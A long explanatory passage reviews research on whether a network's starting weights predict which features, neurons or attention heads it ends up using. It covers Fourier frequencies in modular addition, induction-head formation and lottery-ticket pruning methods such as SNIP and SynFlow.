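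The evidence that a large starting magnitude helps is empirical. In simulations with squaring neurons, He and colleagues varied a frequency's starting magnitude and D. After 10,000 steps, the largest waves were those that had started larger and better aligned. He and colleagues also plot all the frequencies inside one neuron with fully random starting weights, where the winner began with a comparatively large magnitude and a small misalignment. This single example doesn't show how often the rule works. One could test that by applying the rule to all 512 neurons before training and comparing the share of correct picks with the roughly one in 11 expected from random guessing.

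The squaring activation makes the mathematics manageable, but networks that use it often train badly because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest and dominate the output. ReLU networks train reliably and end with the same wave pattern, but the theory for them is less developed. He et al. show that when a ReLU neuron already has a single frequency, a gradient step mostly strengthens that frequency and leaks slightly into its multiples. A wave with r times the frequency receives an update at most about 1/r² as large. This does not show which of several competing frequencies would win in a ReLU neuron.

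The network receives each number as a list of 23 entries, all zero except for a single 1. Every frequency is equally strong in such a list, which is partly why the starting weights decide this race. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs in which some frequencies are stronger than others. It uses the method of Alternating Gradient Flows to show that a network with one hidden layer and vanishingly small starting weights learns the frequencies one at a time, in an order set by their strengths in the input. As in the earlier races, the data determine which frequency the network learns first, but not which neurons learn it.

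### Which frequencies the whole model keeps

We can predict which frequencies the 512-neuron network will use without looking at its starting weights, because it will use all 11. If each neuron were assigned a frequency at random, the chance that any frequency went missing would be below one in 10²⁰. The phase rule helps only to predict which frequency each neuron will learn.

Other models keep only a few frequencies, so we can ask which ones. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models on addition modulo 59, where there are 29 possible frequencies. The models turn each number into 128 trainable values, called its embedding, and pass the embeddings of both numbers through two layers of 100 neurons. Training included strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Usually three to five frequencies survived in the trained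 embedding, each arranging the 59 numbers in a circle, while the others shrank to almost nothing.

Ding and colleagues measured each frequency's signal, its total squared strength across the 128 embedding values. They drew 10 random starting embeddings and ran 50 trials from each, changing the starting weights of the other layers and the random draw of the dataset. A frequency's survival rate, the share of those 50 trials in which it survived, had a correlation of 0.85 with its initial signal. Since only the starting embedding stayed the same across the 50 trials, it helps predict which frequencies survive even when the other weights and the data change. Some frequencies with a large initial signal still died, so the prediction is only probabilistic.

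Experiments support the idea that a frequency's starting signal affects whether it survives training. When Ding and colleagues raised one frequency's signal far above the others before training, it survived in nearly every trial, and when they lowered it far below the others, it rarely did. In another test, they left only two frequencies with a substantial signal. The stronger one always survived, and the weaker one survived more often when they gave it a stronger signal. Occasionally, a frequency that started with almost no signal still survived.

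They also removed all but two frequencies from a starting embedding. The model learned the task with those two alone when they were the strongest frequencies from an earlier, unaltered run, but it struggled and ended up with at least three when the two were chosen at random. They found no clear result for another plausible predictor, whether the starting embedding already looked more like a circle at a given frequency.

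Ding and colleagues' second measure was what they call the initial gradient, the change in a frequency's signal over a single training step, taken at each of the first four steps. Using it means forecasting from a very early checkpoint, because the starting weights alone do not provide it. Weight decay shrank every signal during those steps, and the frequencies whose signals shrank less were more likely to survive. A linear classifier using both signal and gradient separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so predicting that every frequency dies would be right for 83% to 90% of them. The classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence unless its data contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors. The correlation and the interventions are much stronger evidence.

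These experiments predict which features the model will contain, and the phase rule predicts which neuron will learn a given feature. Both predictions rely on knowing the candidate features before training, whereas the original lottery-ticket experiments identified the winning part of a network only after training and pruning it.

### The same starting weights under a different learning rule

So far the training method has stayed fixed. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) kept the data and starting weights the same but changed the learning rule, which computes a signal for each neuron and turns it into weight updates. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learns addition modulo 31 from 60% of the pairs. It groks, meaning it first memorizes the training pairs and only much later gives correct answers on the others.

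To see how many neurons in the first hidden layer the trained network uses, Sager and colleagues take the length a of each neuron's outgoing weights and compute

effective number of neurons = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

The effective number of neurons is 256 if all the outgoing weights are equally long and 1 if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. The reference rule, Adam with weight decay added to the gradient, gave an effective number of about 154. About 84 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth as long as the layer's average. The comparison runs rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights so that every neuron's had the same length, without changing its direction. The effective number rose to about 254, and no neuron was nearly unused. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Both networks still added numbers with waves.

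With the same starting weights, dozens of neurons fell out of use under one learning rule, but they all stayed in use under the other. To predict that a particular neuron will end up unused, we therefore have to specify the learning rule as well as the weights.

The cause is the size of each neuron's gradient relative to its weight decay. Adam receives the two added together and largely cancels the overall size of the sum, so a neuron with a tiny gradient still takes full-sized steps, and these mostly shrink its weights. When Sager and colleagues adjusted only the strength of each neuron's weight decay, the layer became just as evenly used as with equal gradients.

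In a further experiment, they gave neurons gradients of unequal sizes, randomly assigning the sizes once per run. The more unequal the sizes, the fewer neurons the trained network effectively used. When they took the reference rule's own gradient sizes and reshuffled them among the neurons at every step, the network still used the layer's neurons evenly. Neurons seem to drop out when they keep receiving small gradients.

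In the reference runs, the split between used and unused neurons formed during the long delay before generalization. By epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network had memorized the training pairs, but the lengths of the neurons' outgoing weights varied by only about 5%. The split had mostly formed by the time test accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, and it changed little afterwards. It could still be reversed, however. When Sager and colleagues switched a network that had already generalized to equal gradients, its neurons became almost evenly used within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98%.

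The learning rule's effect depends on the optimizer. Seven of the eight alternatives to Adam that they tried gave similarly concentrated layers; the exception was Nero, which normalizes each neuron's gradient separately. With AdamW, a common variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, the layer was already fairly even, and equalizing the gradients raised the effective number only from about 91% of the layer to 96%. He and colleagues used AdamW for their 512-neuron network, so the large effect seen with Adam may not carry over to it.

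The learning rule also changed how strongly the network relied on each frequency. When Sager and colleagues kept only the six strongest input frequencies, test accuracy was 86% for the reference network and 69% for the one trained with equal gradients, which spread its computation over more frequencies. These results are for the whole layer, so they don't show whether individual neurons kept the same frequency under both rules. The two networks start from the same weights, so each neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Comparing the final frequencies of these pairs would show whether the phase rule needs a different version for each optimizer.

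## Induction heads: a predictable small model and an unpredictable larger one

For modular addition, researchers could list every frequency a network might use. Nobody has such a list for a language model, but researchers know a few of its circuits (sets of units that together carry out a function) well enough to recognise them in any trained model. The most studied is the induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns. Researchers can predict fairly accurately when it will form and, in a very small transformer, can also predict from the starting weights which layers will form it. But in a model with 144 heads, three runs that shared most of their starting weights formed it in entirely different heads.

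### The circuit on "a b c a b"

A model that has read "a b c a b" should guess that c comes next, because c followed b the first time. The induction circuit makes this guess in two steps:

1. At every position, a previous-token head attends to the position before and adds the identity of that token to the information stored at the current position. The position of c now also carries "preceded by b".
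2. At the final b, an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with the "preceded by" information at each earlier position. The match is at c, so the head attends there and copies c to the output.

To make the comparison, a head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to, and it attends most where the query and key match best. In this example, the induction head's query encodes "b", and its key at c encodes "preceded by b". Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Survives the Reset* that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean.

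The circuit should therefore work on nonsense, which gives researchers a simple test. They feed the model n random tokens and then the same n tokens again, and compute for each head

prefix-matching score = average attention from position i to position i − n + 1, for i from n + 1 to 2n

On "a b c a b c", the score averages the attention from the second a to the first b, from the second b to the first c, and from the second c to the second a, which follows the first c. A perfect induction head scores 1. Fittschen and colleagues use 128 random tokens and count any head above 0.3 as an induction head. Heads in an untrained model score about 0.006. They count a head as a previous-token head if it gives, on average, more than half of its attention to the preceding position.

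### When the heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that gives the timing before training starts. They trained models of 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context size C (tokens per sequence), and they added Pythia models of up to 7 billion weights. For each run they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and took the point where it began to climb. Their fitted formula is

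updates before the climb = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size did not significantly affect the timing, which also barely changed when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with two more seeds.

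They could also predict from the data whether induction heads would form at all. In one experiment, they generated artificial text and controlled how often a token reappeared in a sequence and how often it was then followed by the same token as the first time. When 10% of tokens were repeats, two-layer models formed induction heads if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less.

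This answers two of the four questions about specialization, whether the function will appear and when. It doesn't show where the function will appear, because Aoyama and colleagues recorded only the highest score in the model, not which head had it.

### Where they form in two layers

In a two-layer model, the induction head has to be in the second layer, above the previous-token head. Adam Scherlis, in a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. The number of heads is less predictable. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares four training runs of one small two-layer model, two of which produced two heads of each kind and two of which produced one of each. In deeper models, the layer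 can vary too. Trott found that previous-token heads in the smallest Pythia model usually formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, came closer to predicting the individual head. Their two-layer model had eight heads in its second layer. Given two images, each followed by a label, and a third image from the same class as one of them, the model had to give the matching label. All eight heads developed some induction behaviour, but head 3 developed it first and most strongly. Singh and colleagues then retrained the model eight times from the same random starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head switched on. Every head could learn the task alone, and head 3 learned it fastest.

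So the head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full model. But this is one correct prediction from one set of starting weights. A random guess would be right one time in eight, and the prediction took eight training runs to make. The rule also failed to predict the order of the remaining heads. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model and ended up second strongest, yet it was the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that head 3, once formed, may have helped head 1 to learn sooner. If heads affect one another in this way, a forecast can't rely only on how fast each head learns alone.

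### Three circuits in a three-layer model

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies such interactions in a model small enough to map completely. The model has three attention layers with one head each, and no neuron layers. Each training sequence contains four pairs of tokens followed by a query token, and the model has to find the pair that starts with the query and output its second token. The tokens' vectors keep changing during training, so the model cannot memorize the pairs and has to form an induction circuit.

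Any two of the three layers can form an induction circuit, with the previous-token head in the earlier layer and the induction head in the later one. This gives three possible circuits, named 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 after their layers. Each circuit has a matching strength, which measures how strongly the later head compares the current token with what the earlier head has written. Musat and colleagues drew the starting matching strengths of circuits 1–2 and 2–3 at random between 0 and 0.6 and set everything else to zero. They trained the model from several thousand such starts. After each run, they tested each circuit with the others removed and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

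The obvious rule is that the circuit with the largest starting weights wins. It works for only one of the three:

| Circuit | Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting strengths that favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | layer 1 | layer 2 | large 1–2 strength and large 2–3 strength |
| 1–3 | layer 1 | layer 3 | large 1–2 strength |
| 2–3 | layer 2 | layer 3 | large 2–3 strength |

Circuit 1–3 often won even though its matching strength always started at zero, and a large strength in a different circuit helped it. To win, circuit 1–2 needed a large strength both of its own and in circuit 2–3, one of its rivals.

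Musat and colleagues attribute this to the way the circuits share layers. Circuits 1–2 and 1–3 both need the head in layer 1 to attend to the previous token, so training that improves this head for one circuit also helps the other. Circuit 2–3 conflicts with both. It needs the head in layer 2 to attend to the previous token, whereas circuit 1–2 needs that head to do the matching. It also needs the head in layer 3 to match against what layer 2 has written, whereas circuit 1–3 needs it to match against what layer 1 has written. A large 2–3 strength can therefore hold back circuit 1–3 and let circuit 1–2 win. This is an interpretation of which circuits won, though Musat and colleagues say the learning curves of 12 further runs appear to support it.

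The boundaries between the regions of starting values fit the same account. The boundaries between circuit 2–3 and each of the other two are very sharp, so the two starting numbers predict whether circuit 2–3 will win, except very close to a boundary. The boundary between circuits 1–2 and 1–3, which cooperate, is blurred.

This model is much simpler than an ordinary transformer. Musat and colleagues fixed the weights that determine what each head copies, and after every training step they removed any change outside seven chosen directions in weight space. They proved that, for this kind of task, a model that starts within a somewhat larger set of interpretable directions stays within it under gradient descent on the average loss, but ordinary random starting weights lie outside that set. In a two-layer model, training restricted to four such directions closely followed unrestricted training,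 which suggests the restriction does not distort the race much, at least in that case.

The three circuits differ in which layers they use, not just in which interchangeable heads, so they need not be equally likely to form. The experiment shows that the starting weights can decide which layers form a circuit, and that predicting the outcome requires knowing how the candidates help and hinder each other. A model with twelve heads per layer has far more candidate circuits.

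### The same random body, trained three times

Fittschen and colleagues trained a model with 127 million weights and 12 layers of 12 heads. They trained it three times on English web text, starting each time from the same randomly initialized transformer body. The body is everything except the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns vectors back into scores for tokens. Each run had its own embeddings, data order and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. After training, they ran the random-token test on all 144 heads.

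The three runs formed induction heads in 12 different places between them, and no two runs shared one (Jaccard overlap 0.00). The 0.3 threshold doesn't explain this, because the scores of all 144 heads were also uncorrelated between runs (mean correlation 0.01).

Fittschen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with bodies that had already been trained once, which they call donors. Before training them again, they discarded each donor's embeddings and output layer, the parts tied to its old vocabulary. One donor had trained on English text, and another on English sentences with each word replaced by its part-of-speech tag. A third had trained on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language in which every opening bracket must eventually close, but brackets of different types may cross.

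| First round of training | Induction heads found in all three runs | Heads that were induction heads in at least one run | Average Jaccard overlap | Average correlation of head scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Shuffle-Dyck | 0 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| part-of-speech tags | 4 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| English | 3 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Earlier training fixed where induction heads formed only when it had already produced them. With the English and part-of-speech donors, the induction heads formed in nearly the same places every time, even though the embeddings, tokenizer and data order changed. The heads that all three runs shared were exactly those that had become induction heads in the first round. The Shuffle-Dyck donor had formed no induction heads in its first round, and in its later runs their locations varied almost as much as in runs from a random body.

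This is a different kind of prediction from the one in the three-layer model. Testing the English donor after its first round identifies the heads that will do induction after the second, but only because those heads already do it. The circuit survives a change of vocabulary and data, but this doesn't show that anyone could have identified the heads before they formed. The runs are also too short to show whether heads would keep doing induction through a long pretraining run.

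Fittschen and colleagues conclude from the random body that neither the architecture nor the initialization determines where induction heads form. Their data support a narrower conclusion, because the three runs started with different weights in the embeddings and output layer, which hold about a fifth of the model's weights. This difference could matter a great deal, since the circuit matches tokens by their identity, which the model represents through its embeddings. A head whose random weights happen to suit one set of embeddings may have no advantage with another.

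Three runs is also a small sample. If the starting weights had no influence and each run picked four of the 144 heads at random, no two of the three runs would share a head about 71% of the time. The lack of overlap is strong evidence that the body does not fix the location by itself, but it does little to rule out that the body makes some heads somewhat more likely than others.

The previous-token heads in the same runs are weak evidence of some influence. No head was a previous-token head in all three runs from the random body, but the average overlap between pairs of runs was 0.14 and the correlation was 0.21. These values are well above chance if previous-token heads can form anywhere in the model, but perhaps not if they always form in the same one or two layers.

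### Moving the circuit, and writing it by hand

The donors also learned English faster. After 10 million words of the second round, the best English donor had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 45% lower than a randomly initialised model. The reduction was 20% for part-of-speech tags and 11% for Shuffle-Dyck. The English donor's lead was largest while it alone had induction heads, and most of it disappeared once the randomly initialised model had formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words. After 300 million words, its lead was about 1%, and the best Shuffle-Dyck donor was ahead of it.

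To check that the circuit caused the early lead, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the English donor into an otherwise random model, which they call grafting. They also did the reverse, giving the same parts of the donor new random weights. They measured the effect after 30 million words as a share of the full donor's gain:

| Parts | Gain when copied into a random model | Gain left when re-randomized in the donor |
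|---|---|---|
| first layer, 2 previous-token heads and 4 induction heads | 79% | 6% |
| first layer and 6 random heads from the same layers | 37% | 28% |
| first layer only | 14% | 30% |
| the 6 circuit heads only | 15% | 59% |

The six circuit heads achieve little without the first layer. Neurons in that layer write the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads use this constant vector to attend by position alone. When Fittschen and colleagues set the output of those neurons to zero, the strongest previous-token head's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, which keeps only the constant, the score was 1.00. Anyone trying to predict a head's future role from its own weights would miss this dependence, which means that weights that produce a previous-token head in one model may not do so in another.

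The constant vector works together with the way the model marks positions. It rotates 32 pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the position, and each pair has its own speed θ. If the query and key are otherwise the same everywhere, the attention score depends only on the distance d between the two positions:

score(d) = sum over the pairs of A cos(θd − φ)

Here A is the strength of a pair and φ is an offset set by the head's weights. If φ = θ for the eight fastest pairs, each of their terms is largest at d = 1, the preceding position. With strengths of 1, these terms add up to 8.00 at distance 1, 6.93 at distance 2 and 4.35 at distance 3. The slowest pairs barely rotate over these distances, so they can subtract a nearly constant 6.93, which leaves totals of 1.07, 0 and −2.58. Larger weights widen the gaps until nearly all the attention goes to the preceding token.

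Fittschen and colleagues used this recipe to write a whole induction circuit by hand. In a random model, they altered the weights of the first layer's neurons, three first-layer heads that copy the current token, two previous-token heads and four induction heads. They used statistics measured on the donor but none of its weights, and they kept the altered weights about as large as ordinary starting weights. Before any training, the four induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the random-token test.

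After 30 million words, this model had a median perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full English donor and 88.4 for a random start. Its induction heads also formed where Fittschen and colleagues had written them. So starting weights can fix where induction heads form, at least when they already contain a working circuit. The choice of head within a layer was arbitrary, since by the swapping argument the same recipe should work just as well in any other head of that layer. Fittschen and colleagues chose the layers to match the donor's and did not try others.

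The most important case for prediction lies between a fully random body and one with a finished circuit, where a head starts with only a small accidental advantage. None of these experiments measures how large that advantage must be to reliably decide the outcome.

### A test that fixes every starting weight

A cleaner version of the random-body experiment would change only the data order and keep the body, embeddings, output layer and tokenizer fixed. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has already publicly released the models needed for this. Three runs of its 160-million-weight model differ from the original only in the data seed. With the original, they make four runs from one set of starting weights, which gives six pairs to compare. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, like the one Fittschen and colleagues used. Changing the seed does slightly more than reorder the data. *PolyPythias*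 explains that the training software shuffles whole documents before cutting them into sequences, so each run also trains on different sequences.

The test would take little computing. One would first confirm that the four models have identical weights at step zero, since Tang and colleagues found some of the released runs mislabelled. One would then give all 144 heads in each model the random-token test at several checkpoints after step 1,000, by which point induction heads should have formed, and measure how far the sets of induction heads overlap between each pair of runs. Comparing this overlap with the overlap after randomly renumbering the heads within each layer would show whether the same heads become induction heads in different runs, or whether only the layers that contain them are the same.

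The mislabelled runs, which repeat the original's starting weights and data order, could serve as a control. If these runs form induction heads in different places, no rule based on the starting weights can predict the heads reliably. If they match the original but the runs with a new data order do not, the difference comes from the data order.

Even if the runs agreed closely, we would still need a rule for picking out the heads in advance, such as choosing those that learn fastest on their own. We could test that rule on the nine other *PolyPythias* runs of this size, each of which has its own starting weights.

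## Lottery tickets and pruning before training

The induction-head experiments followed a circuit that researchers already knew how to recognise. With pruning, which permanently sets some of a network's weights to zero, researchers can study the broader question of which weights a network will need, whatever those weights do. In 2018, researchers found that a small fraction of a network's weights, reset to their random starting values, can often learn the task without the rest. Others have since tried to identify that fraction before training. The best-known methods give a useful estimate of how many weights to keep in each layer, but they choose weights within a layer no better than random selection does.

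### Train, prune, reset, repeat

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Set a fixed share of the remaining weights to zero, often 20%, choosing those with the smallest magnitude.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved starting values and return to step 2, keeping the deleted weights at zero.

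The procedure produces a mask, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. The remaining subnetwork is a winning ticket if, when trained from its original starting weights, it matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps than the full network took. The lottery ticket hypothesis is the claim that a randomly initialized network contains such a subnetwork.

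Frankle and Carbin first tested a network of 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held out from training) 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6% left, it was still as accurate as the full network.

As a control, they kept each mask but drew new starting weights from the same distribution. These redrawn networks began to lose accuracy with 21% of the weights left, whereas the winning tickets did so only at 2.9%. At 21%, a redrawn network took 2.5 times as long as the winning ticket to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. Three small convolutional networks trained to classify photographs gave similar results, and their best tickets were more than three percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

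The control shows that the mask suits its original starting weights. Redrawing the weights also breaks any link between the mask and the order of the units, so the mask might still work on new weights if someone first matched the new network's units to the original's.

### Larger networks need an early checkpoint

The result was weaker in deeper networks. On VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the standard learning rate, and the original starting weights did no better than new random ones. They did find tickets when they raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps. On ResNet-18, another image classifier, they found none at the standard learning rate even with this gradual increase.

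Later work solved the problem by resetting the weights to an early checkpoint instead of step zero. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, describe taking the mask from the fully trained network and giving the remaining weights the values they had at step t. Accuracy improves as t increases from zero and levels off early in training, often after one or two epochs. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, prune much more heavily and reset later, to epoch 7.5 of 160 for ResNet-20, epoch 15 of 160 for VGG-16, and epoch 18 of 90 for ResNet-50, which is trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

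One likely reason is that, in the first steps of training, a change of data order can still lead two copies of a network to solutions separated by a loss barrier, meaning that loss rises along the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues also report that when the weights are reset to their values at step zero, these larger networks reach lower accuracy, and shuffling the mask or redrawing the weights no longer makes a difference. So in those networks, magnitude pruning does not pick out weights with especially useful starting values, even though it uses information from the whole training run.

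In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) tested the original lottery ticket method, which resets weights to their values at step zero, on networks in which each weight is a bell curve of possible values instead of a single number. Subnetworks with as few as a tenth of the weights matched the full network in almost all cases. The relative importance of the mask and the starting weights varied from model to model.

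### The mask comes from the trained network

A winning ticket starts from untrained weights, so it is tempting to conclude that someone could have picked it out before training. But iterative pruning chooses the weights by their size after training. Suppose a network has four weights and we keep the largest two:

| Weight | Starting value | Trained value | Keep, judging by trained size? | Keep, judging by starting size? |
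|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | yes | no |
| B | −0.40 | −0.45 | no | yes |
| C | 0.30 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| D | 0.10 | −0.60 | yes | no |

The ticket consists of A at 0.05 and D at 0.10, but we could not have picked them out from those two values. In real networks, Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets move further during training than other weights, so the winners are not simply weights that started near their final values. Finding a ticket with 3.5% of the weights takes fifteen full training runs. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that the training process finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, but they say they have not shown this.

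The mask also contains information from training. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained a small network on a logic task and kept the largest quarter of its first-layer weights. When they applied this mask to the layer's random starting weights, the network was right 85.6% of the time before any retraining. Retraining raised this to 96.3%, compared with 97.8% for the full network. Much of the solution was therefore already in the mask, which came from the trained weights.

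A network also has no single correct mask. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that they could vary each of the lottery ticket procedure's three main components considerably without changing the overall results. Hayou, He and Dziugaite (2021), in *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning*, started from a trained network's magnitude mask and adjusted it by gradient descent to improve accuracy. When they kept 5% of the weights, the adjusted mask shared only about 3% of its weights with the original, no more than two random masks would share.

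### Removing whole channels

Most of this work deletes individual weights, but a prediction about specialization concerns units. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2019), Liu and colleagues removed whole channels. A channel is a convolutional network's counterpart of a neuron, a filter applied at every position in an image. As Wang recounts, they found that the smaller network that remained could perform as well or better when trained from new random weights than when it kept its trained weights and continued training.

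Permutation symmetry helps explain this. Removing 24 of a layer's 64 channels leaves an ordinary layer of 40. Once those 40 have new random weights, they are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which 24 the researchers removed. Pruning therefore determines only the number of channels in each layer of the new network, and in these experiments that was enough.

Liu and colleagues also deleted individual weights from networks and redrew the starting values of the rest. They found that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still match the full network. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this but found that the starting values mattered under heavier pruning. With a gradually rising learning rate, the original starting values worked with as little as 1.5% of the network left, while redrawn values did much worse.

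Both results concern accuracy. Wang points out that a redrawn network may solve the task through a different internal representation, so its success doesn't rule out that the original starting weights affected which neurons became useful. Liu and colleagues' comparison for channels was also with trained weights, which leaves open whether the original starting weights would have done better than new ones.

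### SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow

A real forecast has to choose the weights before training. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed several scores for doing this, and three became standard points of comparison. The simplest is SNIP, which runs some training data through the untrained network, computes the gradient g of the loss for each weight w, and keeps the weights with the highest

SNIP score = |w × g|

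Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by about −w × g, where g is the loss's gradient with respect to that weight. SNIP scores each weight by the size of this estimate. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.10, and a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 1.0 scores 0.05. SNIP would keep the first over the second, because removing it should change the loss more.

GraSP estimates how deleting each weight would change the size of the network's gradient, which determines how fast the loss falls at the start of training. It deletes the weights whose removal should shrink the gradient least or enlarge it most. SynFlow uses no data. For each path from an input to an output, it multiplies the absolute values of the weights along the path. A weight's score is the sum of these products over all the paths that pass through it. SynFlow deletes the lowest-scoring weights over 100 rounds to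 avoid removing every weight in a layer.

None of these scores measures the differences in learning speed between units that the theory of small networks describes. SNIP would give identical scores to the eight neurons in Wang's experiment, which start with the same output but learn at different speeds. Wang's rescaling divides a neuron's incoming weights and multiplies their gradients by the same factor, so SNIP's w × g stays the same. SynFlow's path products also stay the same, so neither score could identify the neuron that goes on to learn the feature.

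Frankle and colleagues compared the three scores with two simple alternatives, deleting weights at random and deleting the smallest starting weights. This table gives the largest share of weights that each method could delete without lowering the trained network's accuracy:

| Network and images | Random, before training | SynFlow, before training | SNIP, before training | Magnitude, after training |
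|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, no method that pruned before training could delete more weights than random deletion could without losing accuracy. Pruning by magnitude after training could delete 73.8% and 67.2% of the weights, respectively, without losing accuracy. The scores used to prune before training still usually beat random deletion, so they must capture something about the network.

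### Shuffling the mask and redrawing the weights

Frankle and colleagues then tested whether each method's score had found particular weights that were good to keep. They shuffled the entries of each method's mask within each layer, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but in random places. This destroys any match between the mask and the weights, whereas reordering the units moves the weights along with the mask and changes nothing. If a score had found such weights, accuracy should fall after shuffling.

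Randomly shuffling the mask within each layer did not lower accuracy for any of the scores computed before training, and for SynFlow it sometimes raised accuracy. Drawing new starting weights under the original mask did not change accuracy. Both changes do lower accuracy when the mask comes from magnitude pruning after training. The useful part of the scores computed before training is therefore the number of weights to keep in each layer, and one could choose which weights those are at random.

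Deleting the smallest starting weights also works because of these layer proportions. A standard initialization gives each layer its own typical weight size, so a single cut-off for the whole network deletes more weights from some layers than from others. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same typical weight size, the method did no better than random deletion.

In another test, they kept the weights that each score ranked lowest. As expected, this lowered accuracy for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow. It made no difference for GraSP, which casts doubt on the idea behind that score.

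Pruning can also remove whole units, because a channel that loses all its weights drops out. At the heaviest pruning that magnitude pruning after training could withstand, SynFlow emptied 29% to 69% of the channels, depending on the network. SNIP emptied 5% to 32%, and deleting the smallest weights emptied under 1%. Shuffling SynFlow's masks reduced the share of empty channels to between 0% and 13% without lowering accuracy, so SynFlow's choice of which channels to drop brought no benefit.

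*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) offers a partial explanation. Singh and Liu compared the distribution of the kept weights in each layer before and after each change, measuring how far one distribution must shift to become the other. Shuffling and redrawing moved it by 0.008 to 0.016 on average. Random pruning, which ignores the layer proportions, moved it by 0.041 to 0.065. Similar collections of weights may well train to similar accuracy, but this doesn't explain why the weights' positions don't matter, and Singh and Liu don't present it as a full account.

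The weakness is specific to the start of training. When Frankle and colleagues trained the networks for a while before pruning, the accuracy of SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning rose, and shuffling and redrawing began to lower it. The improvement was slow, though. On ResNet-20, a mask taken from the end of training worked well with the weights from step 1,000, but magnitude pruning did not produce an equally good mask until step 25,000. The figures were 2,000 and 26,000 for VGG-16, and 1,000 and 36,000 for ResNet-18. For most of that time, a good subnetwork existed but could not yet be identified from the sizes of the weights.

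### One set of starting weights, thirty data orders

In 2021, Hayou and colleagues tested whether the starting weights alone determine which weights survive pruning. They trained a network on handwritten digits 30 times from the same starting weights, changing only the data order, and pruned it by magnitude after each run. They plotted how often each weight survived, and made similar plots for ResNet-20 trained on photographs.

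In both networks, some weights survived in some runs and not in others. Data order therefore affects the mask even when every starting weight is fixed. Hayou and colleagues take this as a sign that there may be no single best sparse network. Their plots show only the weights whose outcome varied between runs, and the researchers do not report how many weights always survived or were always pruned, so we cannot tell how large the effect is.

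Such counts would give the highest accuracy that any forecast could reach without knowing the data order. If a weight survives in 6 of 30 runs, the best forecast from the starting weights is that it will be pruned, which is right 80% of the time. Averaging this figure over all the weights gives the limit. However, if pruning removes 80% of every layer, always predicting removal is also right 80% of the time.

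If the starting values had no influence on which weights survive, each weight would survive about 20% of the time, and the counts from 30 runs would vary around that value by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A much wider spread would show that the starting values make some weights more likely to survive than others. They probably have some influence, because a weight that starts very small will often still be small after training, as Hayou and colleagues note.

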